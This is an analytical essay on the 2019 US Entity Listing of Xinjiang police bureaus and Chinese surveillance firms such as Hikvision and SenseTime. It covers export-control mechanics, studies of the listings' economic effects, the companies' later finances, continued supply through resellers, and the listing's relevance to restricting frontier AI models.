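# The US Entity Listing of Chinese Surveillance Firms as a Precedent for Denying Frontier AI Models to Repressive State Users

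## What did the United States do to Hikvision, SenseTime and the Xinjiang police in 2019?

On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department added twenty-eight Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations and individuals to which nobody may send American goods, software or technology without a licence. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. The other eight were technology companies, including Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, and SenseTime, which develops facial-recognition software. American export controls have mostly served to keep weapons and weapons technology from hostile armies, but here the government applied them to a police force and its suppliers because of how the force treated the people it policed. The listing is therefore an obvious precedent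 for denying the most capable AI models to police, prison and intelligence services that would use them for repression.

### The agency, the regulations and the committee

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules control US exports of commercial and "dual-use" products, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. They cover nearly everything that is in the United States or comes from there, wherever it is now, and some foreign products made with enough American content or technology. Lawyers describe these items as "subject to the EAR". The EAR generally do not cover software that its maker has published.

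Most controls in the EAR depend on the item being exported. An exporter finds the product's classification number on a control list and checks whether that number needs a licence for the country of destination. Ordinary products not on the list are labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence. The Entity List instead restricts exports to particular customers. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, if a customer's entry covers "all items subject to the EAR", even an EAR99 item needs a licence before it can go to that customer. The requirement therefore applies to office printers as well as servers.

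An interagency body, the End-User Review Committee, decides which organisations go on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury are members. To list an organisation, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so, which is a much lower standard than proof. Adding a name takes a majority vote, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous one, so any one department can keep a name on the list. An organisation gets no hearing before it is listed, though it may later write to the chair to ask for removal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the list's current legal basis, exempts these rules from the usual public comment period. The October 2019 additions took effect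 on the day of publication, with an exception only for goods already aboard a carrier.

### The rule of 9 October 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names twenty government bodies. They are the Public Security Bureau of the Xinjiang Uighur Autonomous Region, which is the region's police headquarters, eighteen municipal, prefectural and county bureaus under it (including those in Urumqi, Kashgar, Hetian and Yili), and the Xinjiang Police College. One of the eighteen is the police arm of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs farms, factories and towns in the region.

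Together, the eight companies supply most of what a modern surveillance system needs. Hikvision and its rival Dahua make cameras and recorders. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu write software that recognises faces and objects. iFlytek specialises in speech recognition, and Xiamen Meiya Pico in extracting data from seized phones and computers. Yixin Science and Technology, which also trades as Ecguard, is the least known. The entries for Hikvision, Dahua, Meiya Pico and Yixin list offices in Urumqi, the regional capital, as well as their headquarters elsewhere in China.

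The committee found that the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the companies were "enabling" them. It listed all twenty-eight for the same reason: they had been implicated in human rights abuses in "China's campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. Although the legal standard refers to specific facts, the published rule has no findings on individual companies and does not identify which camera contract or piece of software put Hikvision or SenseTime on the list. The government may well have had those facts on file, but it published only a single sentence of accusation. That sentence matters as a precedent because it treats supplying tools to an abusive police force as sufficient grounds for listing.

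The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for all items subject to the EAR going to any of the twenty-eight entities. It also withdrew all licence exceptions, which are standing permissions that let exporters skip an application in routine cases. Officials review applications for nearly all items under a presumption of denial, which means they refuse a licence unless the applicant can justify an approval.

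A short list of products is exempt from that default and reviewed case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. These are mostly equipment for detecting chemical, biological, radiological and explosive threats, with the related software and technology, plus consumer protective gear and medical products against chemical or biological agents. The Urumqi police could therefore apply for an American explosives detector and have the application judged on its merits, while an application for an American server would face a presumption of denial. In July 2020, BIS added items needed to detect, identify and treat infectious disease. iFlytek's current entry in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control Policy* includes that exception alongside the original ones.

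### From the chip maker to the reseller

Suppose Hikvision orders image processors from an American chip maker. Before October 2019, the chip maker would have checked the chips' classification, found in most cases that they needed no licence for China, and shipped them. Since the listing, the classification hardly matters. Because the chips are subject to the EAR and Hikvision is a party to the sale, the chip maker must apply to BIS for a licence, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. If the chip maker ships without a licence, it breaks the law.

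The licence requirement also covers sales through a middleman, because it applies whenever a listed organisation is the purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user. If a chip maker sells to a distributor in Shenzhen knowing that the chips are for Hikvision, Hikvision is the end user and the sale needs a licence. If the chip maker does not know, the distributor still needs a licence for the in-country transfer to Hikvision, because an American chip remains subject to the EAR after it leaves the United States. A distributor in Singapore who ships the chips to Hikvision in Hangzhou makes a re-export, which also needs a licence.

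A distributor in Shenzhen has little to fear from American courts, but BIS can tell an exporter that sales to a particular buyer need a licence because that buyer may be acting as a front. It can also put the distributor itself on the Entity List. In December 2022 it listed firms that "represent a risk of diversion" to listed companies, including Hikvision and Huawei, according to *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Since 2024 BIS has also been able to list an address without a company name when too many suspect buyers share it.

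The list therefore works only if BIS keeps it current. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) gives the example of Tenco Technology Company, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. The company changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS had to amend the entry each time. For most of the list's history, a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiaries were also not covered unless BIS named them, even if the parent owned them entirely. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, and Koren and Spicher give an estimate of 20,000 additional companies in China alone. BIS suspended the extension within weeks, and the suspension now runs through 10 January 2027, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026).

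### What a listing leaves free

The October 2019 rule restricts what can be supplied to the listed organisations, but not what can be bought from them. An American shop could go on buying Hikvision cameras, and an American fund could go on holding Hikvision shares, without BIS's permission. Other rules limit purchases. Georgia Tech's *Prohibited Agreements with Huawei, ZTE Corp, Hytera, Hangzhou Hikvision, Dahua* explains to the university's buyers a federal grant rule that prohibits agreements for certain surveillance equipment from Hikvision and Dahua. The ban on importing goods made with Uyghur forced labour has its own list, also called an Entity List, which the Department of Homeland Security runs. That list reached 187 names in August 2026, according to Thompson Hine's *DHS Updates UFLPA Entity List with 43 Additional Chinese Companies* (2026). A BIS listing also differs from a place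 on the Treasury's SDN List, which bars Americans from nearly all dealings with a named party, including services.

Foreign-made parts are the larger gap. A chip made in Taiwan or Korea falls under the EAR because of its American components only if the controlled American content exceeds a threshold, which for China is generally a quarter of the product's value. Below that, the foreign maker could keep supplying Hikvision. But under what BIS calls a foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad also falls under the EAR if certain American technology, software or factory equipment was used to make it. Because most advanced chip factories use American equipment, such a rule can cover a chip that contains no American parts. BIS applies the rule to particular listed companies by adding a numbered footnote to their entries. The best-known case is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, whose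 entries carry footnote 1.

None of the twenty-eight entries added in October 2019 had a footnote at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that cut China off from the most advanced AI chips, attached a new footnote 4 to a different group of twenty-eight organisations already on the list. This group included five of the eight companies listed in 2019 (SenseTime's Beijing company, Dahua, iFlytek, Megvii and Yitu) but not Hikvision, Meiya Pico, Yixin or the Xinjiang police bodies.

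BIS selected the organisations on the basis of computing power. It explained that many supercomputer parts are made abroad with American technology, so ordinary export controls would do little to limit the American contribution. Most of the other organisations in the group were supercomputing centres, chip designers and universities with military ties. In the same rule, BIS mentioned AI surveillance as one of the ways China uses advanced computing "without regard for basic human rights", but it did not use the footnote to tighten the control on the police themselves. After October 2022, Hikvision could still lawfully receive a foreign-made camera chip of modest power if the chip had little American content. The most advanced AI chips required a US licence even if they were foreign-made, because the same rule extended licensing to those chips for every buyer in China.

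### Human rights as a ground for listing

When the committee acted in 2019, the regulations did not mention human rights as a reason for putting anyone on the list. They gave five examples of conduct contrary to US interests: support for terrorists, strengthening the armed forces of states that sponsor terrorism, certain dealings in conventional weapons, obstruction of American inspections, and conduct that risks violating the EAR. The committee relied on the general wording about foreign policy interests, which the five examples only illustrated.

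In July 2020 BIS used the same route to list eleven more organisations, and gave more specific reasons for some of them. Two subsidiaries of the Chinese genomics group BGI were listed for genetic analyses that furthered the repression of Muslim minorities, according to BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*. Another of the eleven, the textile company Changji Esquel, sued, arguing that Congress had never authorised listings for human rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument in 2022. It held that such listings fall "comfortably within" a clause of the 2018 act that lets the Commerce Secretary take other necessary actions not prohibited by law, and stressed that courts owe the executive deference in foreign affairs.

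In March 2023 BIS amended the listing criteria to state expressly that US foreign policy interests include "the protection of human rights throughout the world" (Federal Register, 2023). It added the same words to the provision under which it can warn exporters about a particular buyer. BIS presented the amendment as confirming a longstanding position, and that claim had some support. A 1979 congressional report had described foreign policy controls as a means of changing another country's human rights policy. Two listing rules, from 2012 and 2014, had also mentioned human rights, but only in connection with export control violations. The committee went further in 2019 when it listed a police force for its treatment of its own population, before any court had ruled on whether that was a valid ground.

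The same notice also applies the human rights ground to the Nicaraguan National Police, the country's entire police force, which it finds responsible for or complicit in serious human rights abuses. The presumption of denial for that entry has no exceptions, not even for explosives detectors. More than three years after listing Hikvision, BIS also used the notice to add five small electronics companies in Xinjiang individually. According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Entity List Criteria Mod Right Based Additions*, Reuters identified four of the companies named in the notice as Hikvision subsidiaries. One of the five has its office in the same block of the same Urumqi building as an address in Hikvision's own 2019 entry.

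By July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted 103 entities that it had listed for human rights reasons. Its *Commerce Adds 8 Entities to the Entity List* (2024) records eight more on 10 December 2024, two in China, two in Burma and four in Russia. That makes 111, unless the list changed in other ways between those dates. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, counts another 143 additions to the whole list in 2025 but does not sort them by reason. Koren and Spicher found no additions between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, the longest gap since 2008. The legal ground for listing an abusive police force is therefore firmer than it was in 2019, but the government has, at least for a time, stopped adding to the list.

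### A chip, a file and a service

The restrictions described so far apply to items that move from one holder to another. A program that an American company sends to Hikvision is such an item, just as a chip is. Whether an AI model counts as one depends on how people access it.

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers learned during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. A copy held by the Urumqi police would be much like a crate of chips in Hikvision's warehouse. It would have crossed a border at a definite moment, the police could pass it on, and the developer could not recall it.

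Most of the leading American models do not reach their users in that way. They are hosted, meaning that the weights stay on computers the developer or a cloud company controls. Customers send requests over the internet, either by typing into a website or from their own software through an application programming interface (API). A police analyst who wanted ten thousand intercepted messages translated and summarised would upload the messages and get summaries back, without receiving the model. Other models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer then has no customer to refuse, and publication generally takes software outside the EAR anyway.

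The 2019 rule fits hosted AI models badly. It applies to the export, re-export or transfer of an item, and with a hosted model it is hard to identify the item or the moment it changes hands. But the provider can see a user's account and close it at any time, even after years of use, whereas a chip maker loses its influence once the chips ship. If the law could cover hosted services, refusing service might have more effect than refusing chips had on Hikvision.

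## What did listing do to the firms and their American suppliers?

Listing shrank the average listed Chinese firm, at least among those that kept publishing accounts, and hurt their American suppliers financially. Hikvision and SenseTime don't fit that average well. Hikvision now sells over 80% more than it did before its October 2019 listing, and SenseTime, which was already losing money before it was listed, reported its first profit as a public company in 2026. The mismatch is partly due to how economists measure a listing's effect and partly due to other pressures on the same firms.

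### Listed and unlisted firms compared

The broadest measurement is in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026) by Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, three economists at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. They used company accounts for 2012 to 2024 from Orbis, a commercial database. Of the 1,227 Chinese names on the Entity List, 660 had some financial data in Orbis and 149 had enough to analyse, including at least three years of accounts after listing. They compared these firms with about 115,000 unlisted Chinese firms in the same industries.

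Albertson and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much listed and unlisted firms changed over the same period. If a listed camera maker's yearly sales rise from 100 to 110 while sales at similar unlisted firms rise from 100 to 150, it sells 27% less than it would have had it kept pace. The method counts that shortfall as the effect of the listing, even though the camera maker grew. This is valid only if the listed firm would otherwise have kept pace, which nobody can observe. Economists check it indirectly by testing whether the two groups moved together before the listing, and Albertson and colleagues report that they did. Because BIS listed firms in different years, the researchers compared each year's newly listed firms only with firms that were not on the list at the time, and gave more weight to those that had resembled the listed firms beforehand.

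Over the five years after listing, the firms' revenue averaged 58% below the level the comparison implied. Staff numbers were 33% lower, total assets 36% and cash 51%. The revenue shortfall grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, and the staff shortfall from 17% to 64%. There was no statistically significant change in profit before tax or in the solvency ratio, which is the share of a firm's assets funded by its owners rather than its lenders. Albertson and colleagues conclude that listing shrinks firms but does not, on average, put them out of business.

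Listing restricts what a firm can buy, so a fall in its sales is an odd result. Albertson and colleagues offer three explanations and cannot choose between them. A firm that loses American components may make worse products and lose customers. Customers may treat the listing as a warning and buy elsewhere. Or the firm may have orders but lack the parts to fill them. Revenue fell in every group of industries the study examined, and fastest in electronics and computers. Yet assets did not fall significantly at the electronics and computer firms, and Albertson and colleagues suggest that state support or easy domestic credit may have protected some of them.

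### How far to trust the 58%

The percentages may be too large because of the way economists handle logarithms. Albertson and colleagues estimated the effect on the logarithm of revenue, which stops a few giant firms from dominating the result. People often read a gap between two logarithms directly as a percentage. For small gaps this is harmless, since a gap of 0.05 means a fall of 4.9%. For large gaps it is not. A gap of 0.58 means that revenue is e^(−0.58), or about 0.56, of what it would have been, which is a fall of 44%. The authors do not say in their text whether they made this conversion. If they did not, the falls are smaller than they report:

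| Measure | Reported fall | Fall if the reported figure is an unconverted logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, five-year average | 58% | 44% |
| Revenue, first year | 35% | 30% |
| Revenue, fifth year | 82% | 56% |
| Staff, five-year average | 33% | 28% |
| Total assets, five-year average | 36% | 30% |
| Cash, five-year average | 51% | 40% |

Even the smaller figures amount to a severe loss. A more serious problem is that the sample excludes firms that collapsed quickly, because a firm needed three years of accounts after its listing to be included. The finding that solvency held up is partly a product of that rule. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a firm may vanish from Orbis without failing, for example because it has stopped borrowing abroad and no longer needs an international credit rating. The fifth-year figure covers an even narrower group, since it includes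 only firms that BIS listed before 2020. BIS listed Huawei and many of its affiliates in 2019 and later restricted their access to foreign-made chips as well. If some of those affiliates are in the sample, their troubles would strongly affect the 82% figure.

The sample also seems to contain no company as large as Hikvision. Its average listed firm had 637 employees and yearly revenue of about 700 million renminbi (RMB), or roughly $100 million, with a standard deviation of about RMB 530 million. Hikvision took in about RMB 40 billion in the first nine months of 2019 alone. One record of that size among the 763 yearly records of listed firms would have pushed the standard deviation above RMB 1 billion, so the data must have left out the largest firms or had its extreme values trimmed. The result therefore applies much better to mid-sized suppliers than to Hikvision, the world's largest surveillance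 camera maker.

The 58% estimate also doesn't show whether a listed firm moved its contracts to a sister company. Business groups had reason to do this, since subsidiaries that BIS had not named usually escaped the restrictions. If they did, part of the 58% would reflect revenue that moved within the group rather than revenue the group lost. Albertson and colleagues cite a study by He and Lyu, which found that innovation rose at unlisted members of a business group after BIS listed another member. That would fit a transfer of work within the group, but it does not prove one.

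### Research spending and subsidies

The effects look far smaller among companies with shares on China's stock exchanges. In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) studied manufacturing and information technology firms trading in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2015 to 2022. They paired each firm on the Entity List with one that was not on it but had been about equally likely to be added, based on earlier productivity, subsidies and ownership. Total income did not change significantly. Total assets fell by about 6%, but that result disappeared when they used Albertson and colleagues' estimation method.

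The studies probably disagree partly because they sampled different firms. Hikvision, Dahua, iFlytek and Meiya Pico all trade on the Shenzhen exchange, so they are the kind of company that Hayakawa and Yang studied. Such companies are larger, generally report for the whole group, and can expect state help. Hayakawa and Yang also treated every publicly traded member of a listed firm's group as sanctioned, which makes a transfer within the group less likely to look like a loss. But they had few listed firms in their sample and followed them for only one year after the year of listing, so their null results cannot rule out the slow decline that Albertson and colleagues found in later years.

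Studies disagree about whether listing makes Chinese firms more innovative. Several economists reported that it does, perhaps because losing American technology forces the firms to invent their own. According to Hayakawa and Yang's summary, Shen and colleagues and Anwar and colleagues found increases in patents or in research spending relative to assets. Hu and colleagues found an increase in relative research spending but little or no change in patents, and Cao and colleagues found fewer patents. Hayakawa and Yang themselves found no significant change in research spending.

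They attribute much of the apparent increase in research ratios to shrinking assets. A firm with assets of RMB 1 billion that spends RMB 50 million on research has a research ratio of 5%. If its assets shrink to RMB 940 million and its research budget stays the same, the ratio rises to 5.3%. Huawei is an exception that may have shaped the popular impression that listed firms spent more on research. Its research spending grew from RMB 131.6 billion in 2019 to RMB 161.5 billion in 2022, while its sales fell.

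Government money may have kept research budgets steady elsewhere. Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23% in the year of listing. The increase went to firms facing a presumption of denial, while firms whose license applications BIS reviews case by case built up inventories. The evidence is therefore weak that listing either set off a burst of invention or reduced research.

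### What American suppliers lost

Every refused licence also means a lost sale for an American exporter. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), a team that included economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used a database of supplier relationships to identify 156 publicly traded American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on one of three lists: the Entity List, a list of military buyers, or a list of companies whose use of American goods it could not verify. After an announcement, the average supplier's share price fell by 2.5% relative to what market movements predicted, a loss in market value of $857 million per company and about $130 billion in total.

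Affected suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% compared with similar exporters to China, and their operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Banks lent them less and charged them more. For these estimates, Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 suppliers whose share price had reacted little to a customer's first listing, so the percentages apply to the companies with the most at stake. They report similar but noisier results with those suppliers included. The $130 billion covers all kinds of Chinese customers from 2010 to 2022, with telecommunications and transport firms prominent among them, and most of it is unrelated to Xinjiang.

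Suppliers went further than the law required. They ended between 50% and 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and they signed up far fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared these customers would later be listed or would quietly resell to listed firms. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not make up the loss with new customers at home or in allied countries.

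The listed Chinese firms adapted faster. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue rose at companies outside the United States that already sold to them, especially in countries allied with Washington. Crosignani and colleagues measured these companies' total revenue, not their sales to listed firms, so it is a plausible inference that the increase came from those firms. They cite ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, which kept selling to large Chinese firms for years after American controls had stopped its competitors from doing so.

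In *Back & Forth 5*, part of a debate series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a critic of the study debates Marco Macchiavelli, one of its co-authors. The critic agrees that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that the test should be whether American firms keep their lead over foreign rivals, which requires cutting off supply from other countries as well. That test suits a technological race better than a human rights listing, which is meant to keep tools from an abusive police force whoever is ahead. But both sides see foreign suppliers as the weak point, and the October 2019 rule did little to restrain them.

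### Other restrictions on the same two companies

Albertson and colleagues chose to study the Entity List alone, while noting that the United States can apply several measures to one firm. Their estimates therefore include whatever else happened to listed firms after the listing. For Hikvision and SenseTime that was a good deal:

| Measure | What it stops | Hikvision | SenseTime |
|---|---|---|---|
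| Federal procurement ban | Government purchases of the equipment and, a year later, contracts with firms that use it | From August 2019 | Not named |
| Entity List | Supply of items subject to the EAR | October 2019 | October 2019 |
| Investment ban | American purchases of the company's shares | From January 2021 | Named in December 2021 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules | Approval of new equipment for sale in the United States | From November 2022 | Not named |
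| Footnote 4 to the Entity List | Supply of many foreign-made items for advanced computing | Not included | October 2022 |

Congress wrote the procurement ban into the 2018 defence act, more than a year before the listing. The grant rule that Georgia Tech explains to its buyers comes from the same act. The FCC, which must approve most electronic equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States, stopped approving new Hikvision products four years after the act. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's power to do so but told it to narrow its definition of critical infrastructure.

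These measures should affect different parts of a company's accounts. The procurement ban and the FCC rules reduce sales in the United States. The investment ban makes it harder to raise money from Americans and may depress the share price. The Entity List raises the cost of parts or lowers product quality, and can also deter customers abroad. A weak Chinese economy reduces sales in China, where both companies earn most of their revenue.

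### Hikvision since 2019

Hikvision stockpiled parts before the listing took effect in October 2019, and its profit rose by 17% in the third quarter of that year, which ended nine days before the listing. A year later, third-quarter profit grew by only 0.12%, although revenue grew by 11.5%, according to GIT Sicherheit's *Hikvision reports Q3 2020 financial results* (2020), a notice in a German security trade magazine. The pandemic explains some of the slowdown in profit growth, but financial accounts cannot show how much.

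Since then Hikvision has kept growing, though unevenly. Revenue for the first nine months of 2020 was RMB 42.0 billion, 5.5% more than a year earlier, which implies about RMB 39.8 billion for the same months of 2019, the last comparable period before the listing. Hikvision's third-quarter report, *2026年三季度报告* (2026), gives revenue of RMB 74.0 billion for the same months of 2026, 86% more than in 2019, or growth of about 9% a year. Nine-month profit rose by about 61% between 2019 and 2026, from roughly RMB 8.0 billion to RMB 12.9 billion.

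Hikvision had grown faster before the listing, by about 19% in 2018. A difference-in-differences study might attribute some of the slowdown to the listing, perhaps correctly, but the bad years came well after 2019. Profit reached a record RMB 16.8 billion in 2021, then fell by nearly a quarter in 2022, a year of lockdowns in China. It fell a further 15% in 2024, while revenue rose by 3.5%, according to Quartr's *Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology (002415) H2 2024 earnings summary*. In 2025, by the company's own account in Hikvision (2026), revenue did not grow but profit recovered by 18.5%. In Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), managers told shareholders that they had shifted their attention from revenue growth to the quality of operations.

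Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, is a rough test of whether the listing pushed Hikvision onto worse or more expensive components. Hikvision's margin did not obviously suffer. Yicai's *海康威视上半年净利润增近四成 全年营收有望破千亿* (2026), a Chinese business newspaper report, puts it between 42% and 46% in recent years and at almost 50% in the first half of 2026. Hikvision credits stronger products, a trimmed range, less price-cutting among Chinese manufacturers and a favourable turn in the industry cycle. It has also spent more than 10% of its revenue on research in each of the past six years. The test is not conclusive, because a company struggling to replace its parts could still raise its margin by leaving unprofitable markets. Intermediaries also continued to supply some American parts, which would have reduced the listing's effect.

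The sources of Hikvision's growth have changed more than the total. According to Yicai's figures, revenue in the first half of 2026 was about RMB 5.0 billion higher than a year earlier. About two thirds of the increase, some RMB 3.4 billion, came from newer businesses such as robots, thermal imaging, data storage and car electronics. Overseas sales of its main products rose by 5.8%, or about RMB 0.7 billion, and Hikvision says unrest in some regions held them back. Revenue from the division that sells to Chinese public bodies, including the police, grew by 4.7% to RMB 5.8 billion, about an eighth of the total.

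Subsidies explain little of this. In the first nine months of 2026 Hikvision recorded RMB 164 million in government grants, just over 1% of its profit, though that figure excludes grants tied to its regular operations. Hikvision is also still stockpiling. Its cash from operations fell by 47% over the same nine months, mainly, it said, because it spent more on purchases and stock. Rising component prices may explain that spending just as well as fear of new American rules.

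The listing may have slowed Hikvision, but its accounts don't show the halving that the MITRE figures would suggest for an average firm. Only the procurement ban and the FCC rules restricted its sales directly, and they applied in the United States, one of its many foreign markets. Hikvision reports that its main products brought in RMB 27.2 billion outside China in 2025, about 29% of revenue, with steady growth in emerging markets.

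### SenseTime since 2019

SenseTime lost money from the start, so its losses are weak evidence of the Entity List's effect. It lost about RMB 3.4 billion in 2018, the year before the listing. Its revenue grew from about RMB 3.0 billion in 2019 to RMB 4.7 billion in 2021, while the listing was the only major American restriction on it. The entry named SenseTime's Beijing company, and other companies in the group could still buy American products under their own names.

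The investment ban did more visible damage. On 10 December 2021, as SenseTime was about to price its initial public offering in Hong Kong, the US Treasury added it to the list of companies whose shares Americans may not buy. SenseTime postponed the offering, rewrote it to exclude American investors and relaunched it within days. Its shares began trading on 30 December, after a delay of a few weeks. It raised about $740 million, close to its original target, with Chinese state-backed funds among the main buyers.

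SenseTime's revenue fell to about RMB 3.4 billion in 2023, and it lost more than RMB 6 billion each year in 2022 and 2023. It then moved much of its business from image recognition to generative AI. SenseTime (2026) reported that generative AI brought in RMB 2.33 billion of its RMB 2.91 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Its other products, including the facial recognition that first drew American attention, brought in less than RMB 600 million.

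SenseTime also announced a net profit of RMB 620 million for those six months, against a loss of about RMB 1.5 billion a year earlier. But on the company's own adjusted measure, which excludes items such as changes in the value of its investments, it still lost RMB 390 million. TMTPost's *商汤的6亿利润，从哪来？* ("Where did SenseTime's 600 million profit come from?") attributes the profit to the company's investments and says the core business reduced its losses.

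Some of SenseTime's trouble comes from customers who have not paid. The Chinese financial news outlet Caixin reports in *商汤上半年营收扭亏 三年以上应收账款占比近五成* (2026) that customers owe the company RMB 3.26 billion in bills more than three years old, 46% of its total receivables. Those bills date from before the middle of 2023, when SenseTime still earned most of its revenue from its older products, so they probably belong to that business. Tight budgets among its customers, many of them public bodies, are a likelier cause of the unpaid bills than an American export rule.

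American controls do affect SenseTime's new business by restricting its access to computing power. Training and running generative models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and every buyer in China needs an American licence for these, whether or not BIS has listed it. In July 2026 Caixin reported that SenseTime planned five computing clusters of more than 10,000 Chinese-made processors each.

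## Did listing reduce the surveillance it was aimed at?

Listing probably did not reduce the surveillance by much. American technology kept reaching Chinese police after 2019, though more slowly and often through resellers. By 2019, the Xinjiang police had already built the core of their system. Hikvision gave up five contracts in the region, but not until five years after it was listed. Researchers have found no sign that surveillance there has declined. They have not measured whether it would have grown faster without the listing, so a modest effect remains possible.

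### American technology in police systems

The fullest account of what the police kept buying comes from the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, and is based on leaked emails, Chinese government documents and thousands of procurement notices. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that the flow of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, after public outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang. Nvidia and Intel had been working with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras, but stopped when the sanctions were imposed. IBM had helped Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, design national police systems, and suspended business with it in 2019.

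Some companies withdrew at other times and for other reasons. According to the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*, IBM says it barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet in 2015, four years before the listing. Thermo Fisher, which makes DNA testing kits, stopped selling in Xinjiang in 2021 and in Tibet in 2024, but in 2025 it was still promoting its kits to police elsewhere in China.

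Much of the trade continued. Kang found that Nvidia and Intel chips remained critical to Chinese policing systems in 2025, and that contracts to maintain IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products were common, often with third parties. As late as 2022, Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold storage devices and cloud software to police in Tibet and Xinjiang, and to organisations there that passed data to police. The AP's account does not distinguish the listed Xinjiang bureaus from the unlisted Tibetan ones, so it is unclear how many of these sales needed a licence. Four lawyers told the AP that such sales could go against at least the spirit of American export law, but the companies denied this.

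Resellers explain much of this. Chinese police usually award contracts for foreign equipment to third parties rather than the manufacturer, according to *Cameras and Software*, part of a study of police purchasing by the online magazine ChinaFile. The licence requirement binds these resellers too, but it is hard to enforce inside China, and a manufacturer that sells through general distributors may never learn who the final customer was. Haver found in a 2022 study, *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*, that Chinese police were still regularly acquiring American products three years after the listings.

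Tighter controls on advanced chips have not closed this route. In November 2026 AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) described a listed university with close ties to the Chinese army that had bought the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, the month before. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported purchases by several listed universities, and Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found the same at a listed computing centre. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, attributes the leakage of restricted chips to smuggling, obscure vendors and resale through third countries. These buyers are laboratories rather than police forces,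 but they are on the same list, and if they can obtain an H200, a police bureau can presumably obtain an ordinary processor.

### A school in Yanqi

Most surveillance needs only ordinary processors. For the C4ADS study *Hardwired Repression*, Kondi (2026) searched records of about 420,000 projects that Xinjiang authorities had approved, looking for those that mentioned data centres. One was a "smart campus" at the Yanqi Vocational Technical School, which the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC) runs. Researchers have described vocational schools in the region as places of indoctrination and forced assimilation.

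The October 2024 contract, worth about $113,000, calls for fifteen Hikvision face-recognition terminals, five for the canteen and ten for building entrances. Each can store 50,000 faces and identify one in under a fifth of a second. When a student breaks a curfew or enters a forbidden area, the system sends an alert with the student's photograph. Ten ASUS desktop computers with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards process the images. The graphics cards are gaming models, and none is powerful enough to need a licence for export to China on technical grounds.

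The Entity List could control even these cards, since it covers everything subject to the EAR. But BIS had listed the XPCC's police, not its schools. Hikvision was listed, but it supplied terminals to the project and did not buy the computers. A contractor could therefore order American-made parts and Hikvision terminals from separate sellers and combine them on site without making Hikvision a party to any American sale. The United States has also sanctioned the XPCC itself, yet Kondi found that XPCC projects still required compatibility with Western products. A specification does not prove that the products were delivered, and Kondi warns against treating the case as evidence of a general trend.

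American officials have long known that the parts are ordinary. Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, began drafting a rule on surveillance equipment in 2016. He told the AP that "99 percent of all of those applications are perfectly benign" and that a ban on cameras able to read faces would wreck international trade (Burke, Kang and Tau, 2025, *The U.S. keeps warning about China's surveillance tech threat*). Colleagues found the draft too complicated, and it failed. In 2024, BIS proposed an updated version that covered face recognition and many more police and intelligence buyers, but it stalled after industry objected.

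### Subsidiaries and rented computers

Hikvision's subsidiaries were another gap. In 2017, five of them took on surveillance contracts with local governments in Xinjiang. Four are named after counties in the south of the region (Luopu, Moyu, Pishan and Yutian), and the fifth is named after Urumqi. BIS did not list the five until March 2023. For more than three years after Hikvision was listed, an American supplier could therefore sell them ordinary parts, provided that neither Hikvision itself nor a listed police bureau was a party to the sale.

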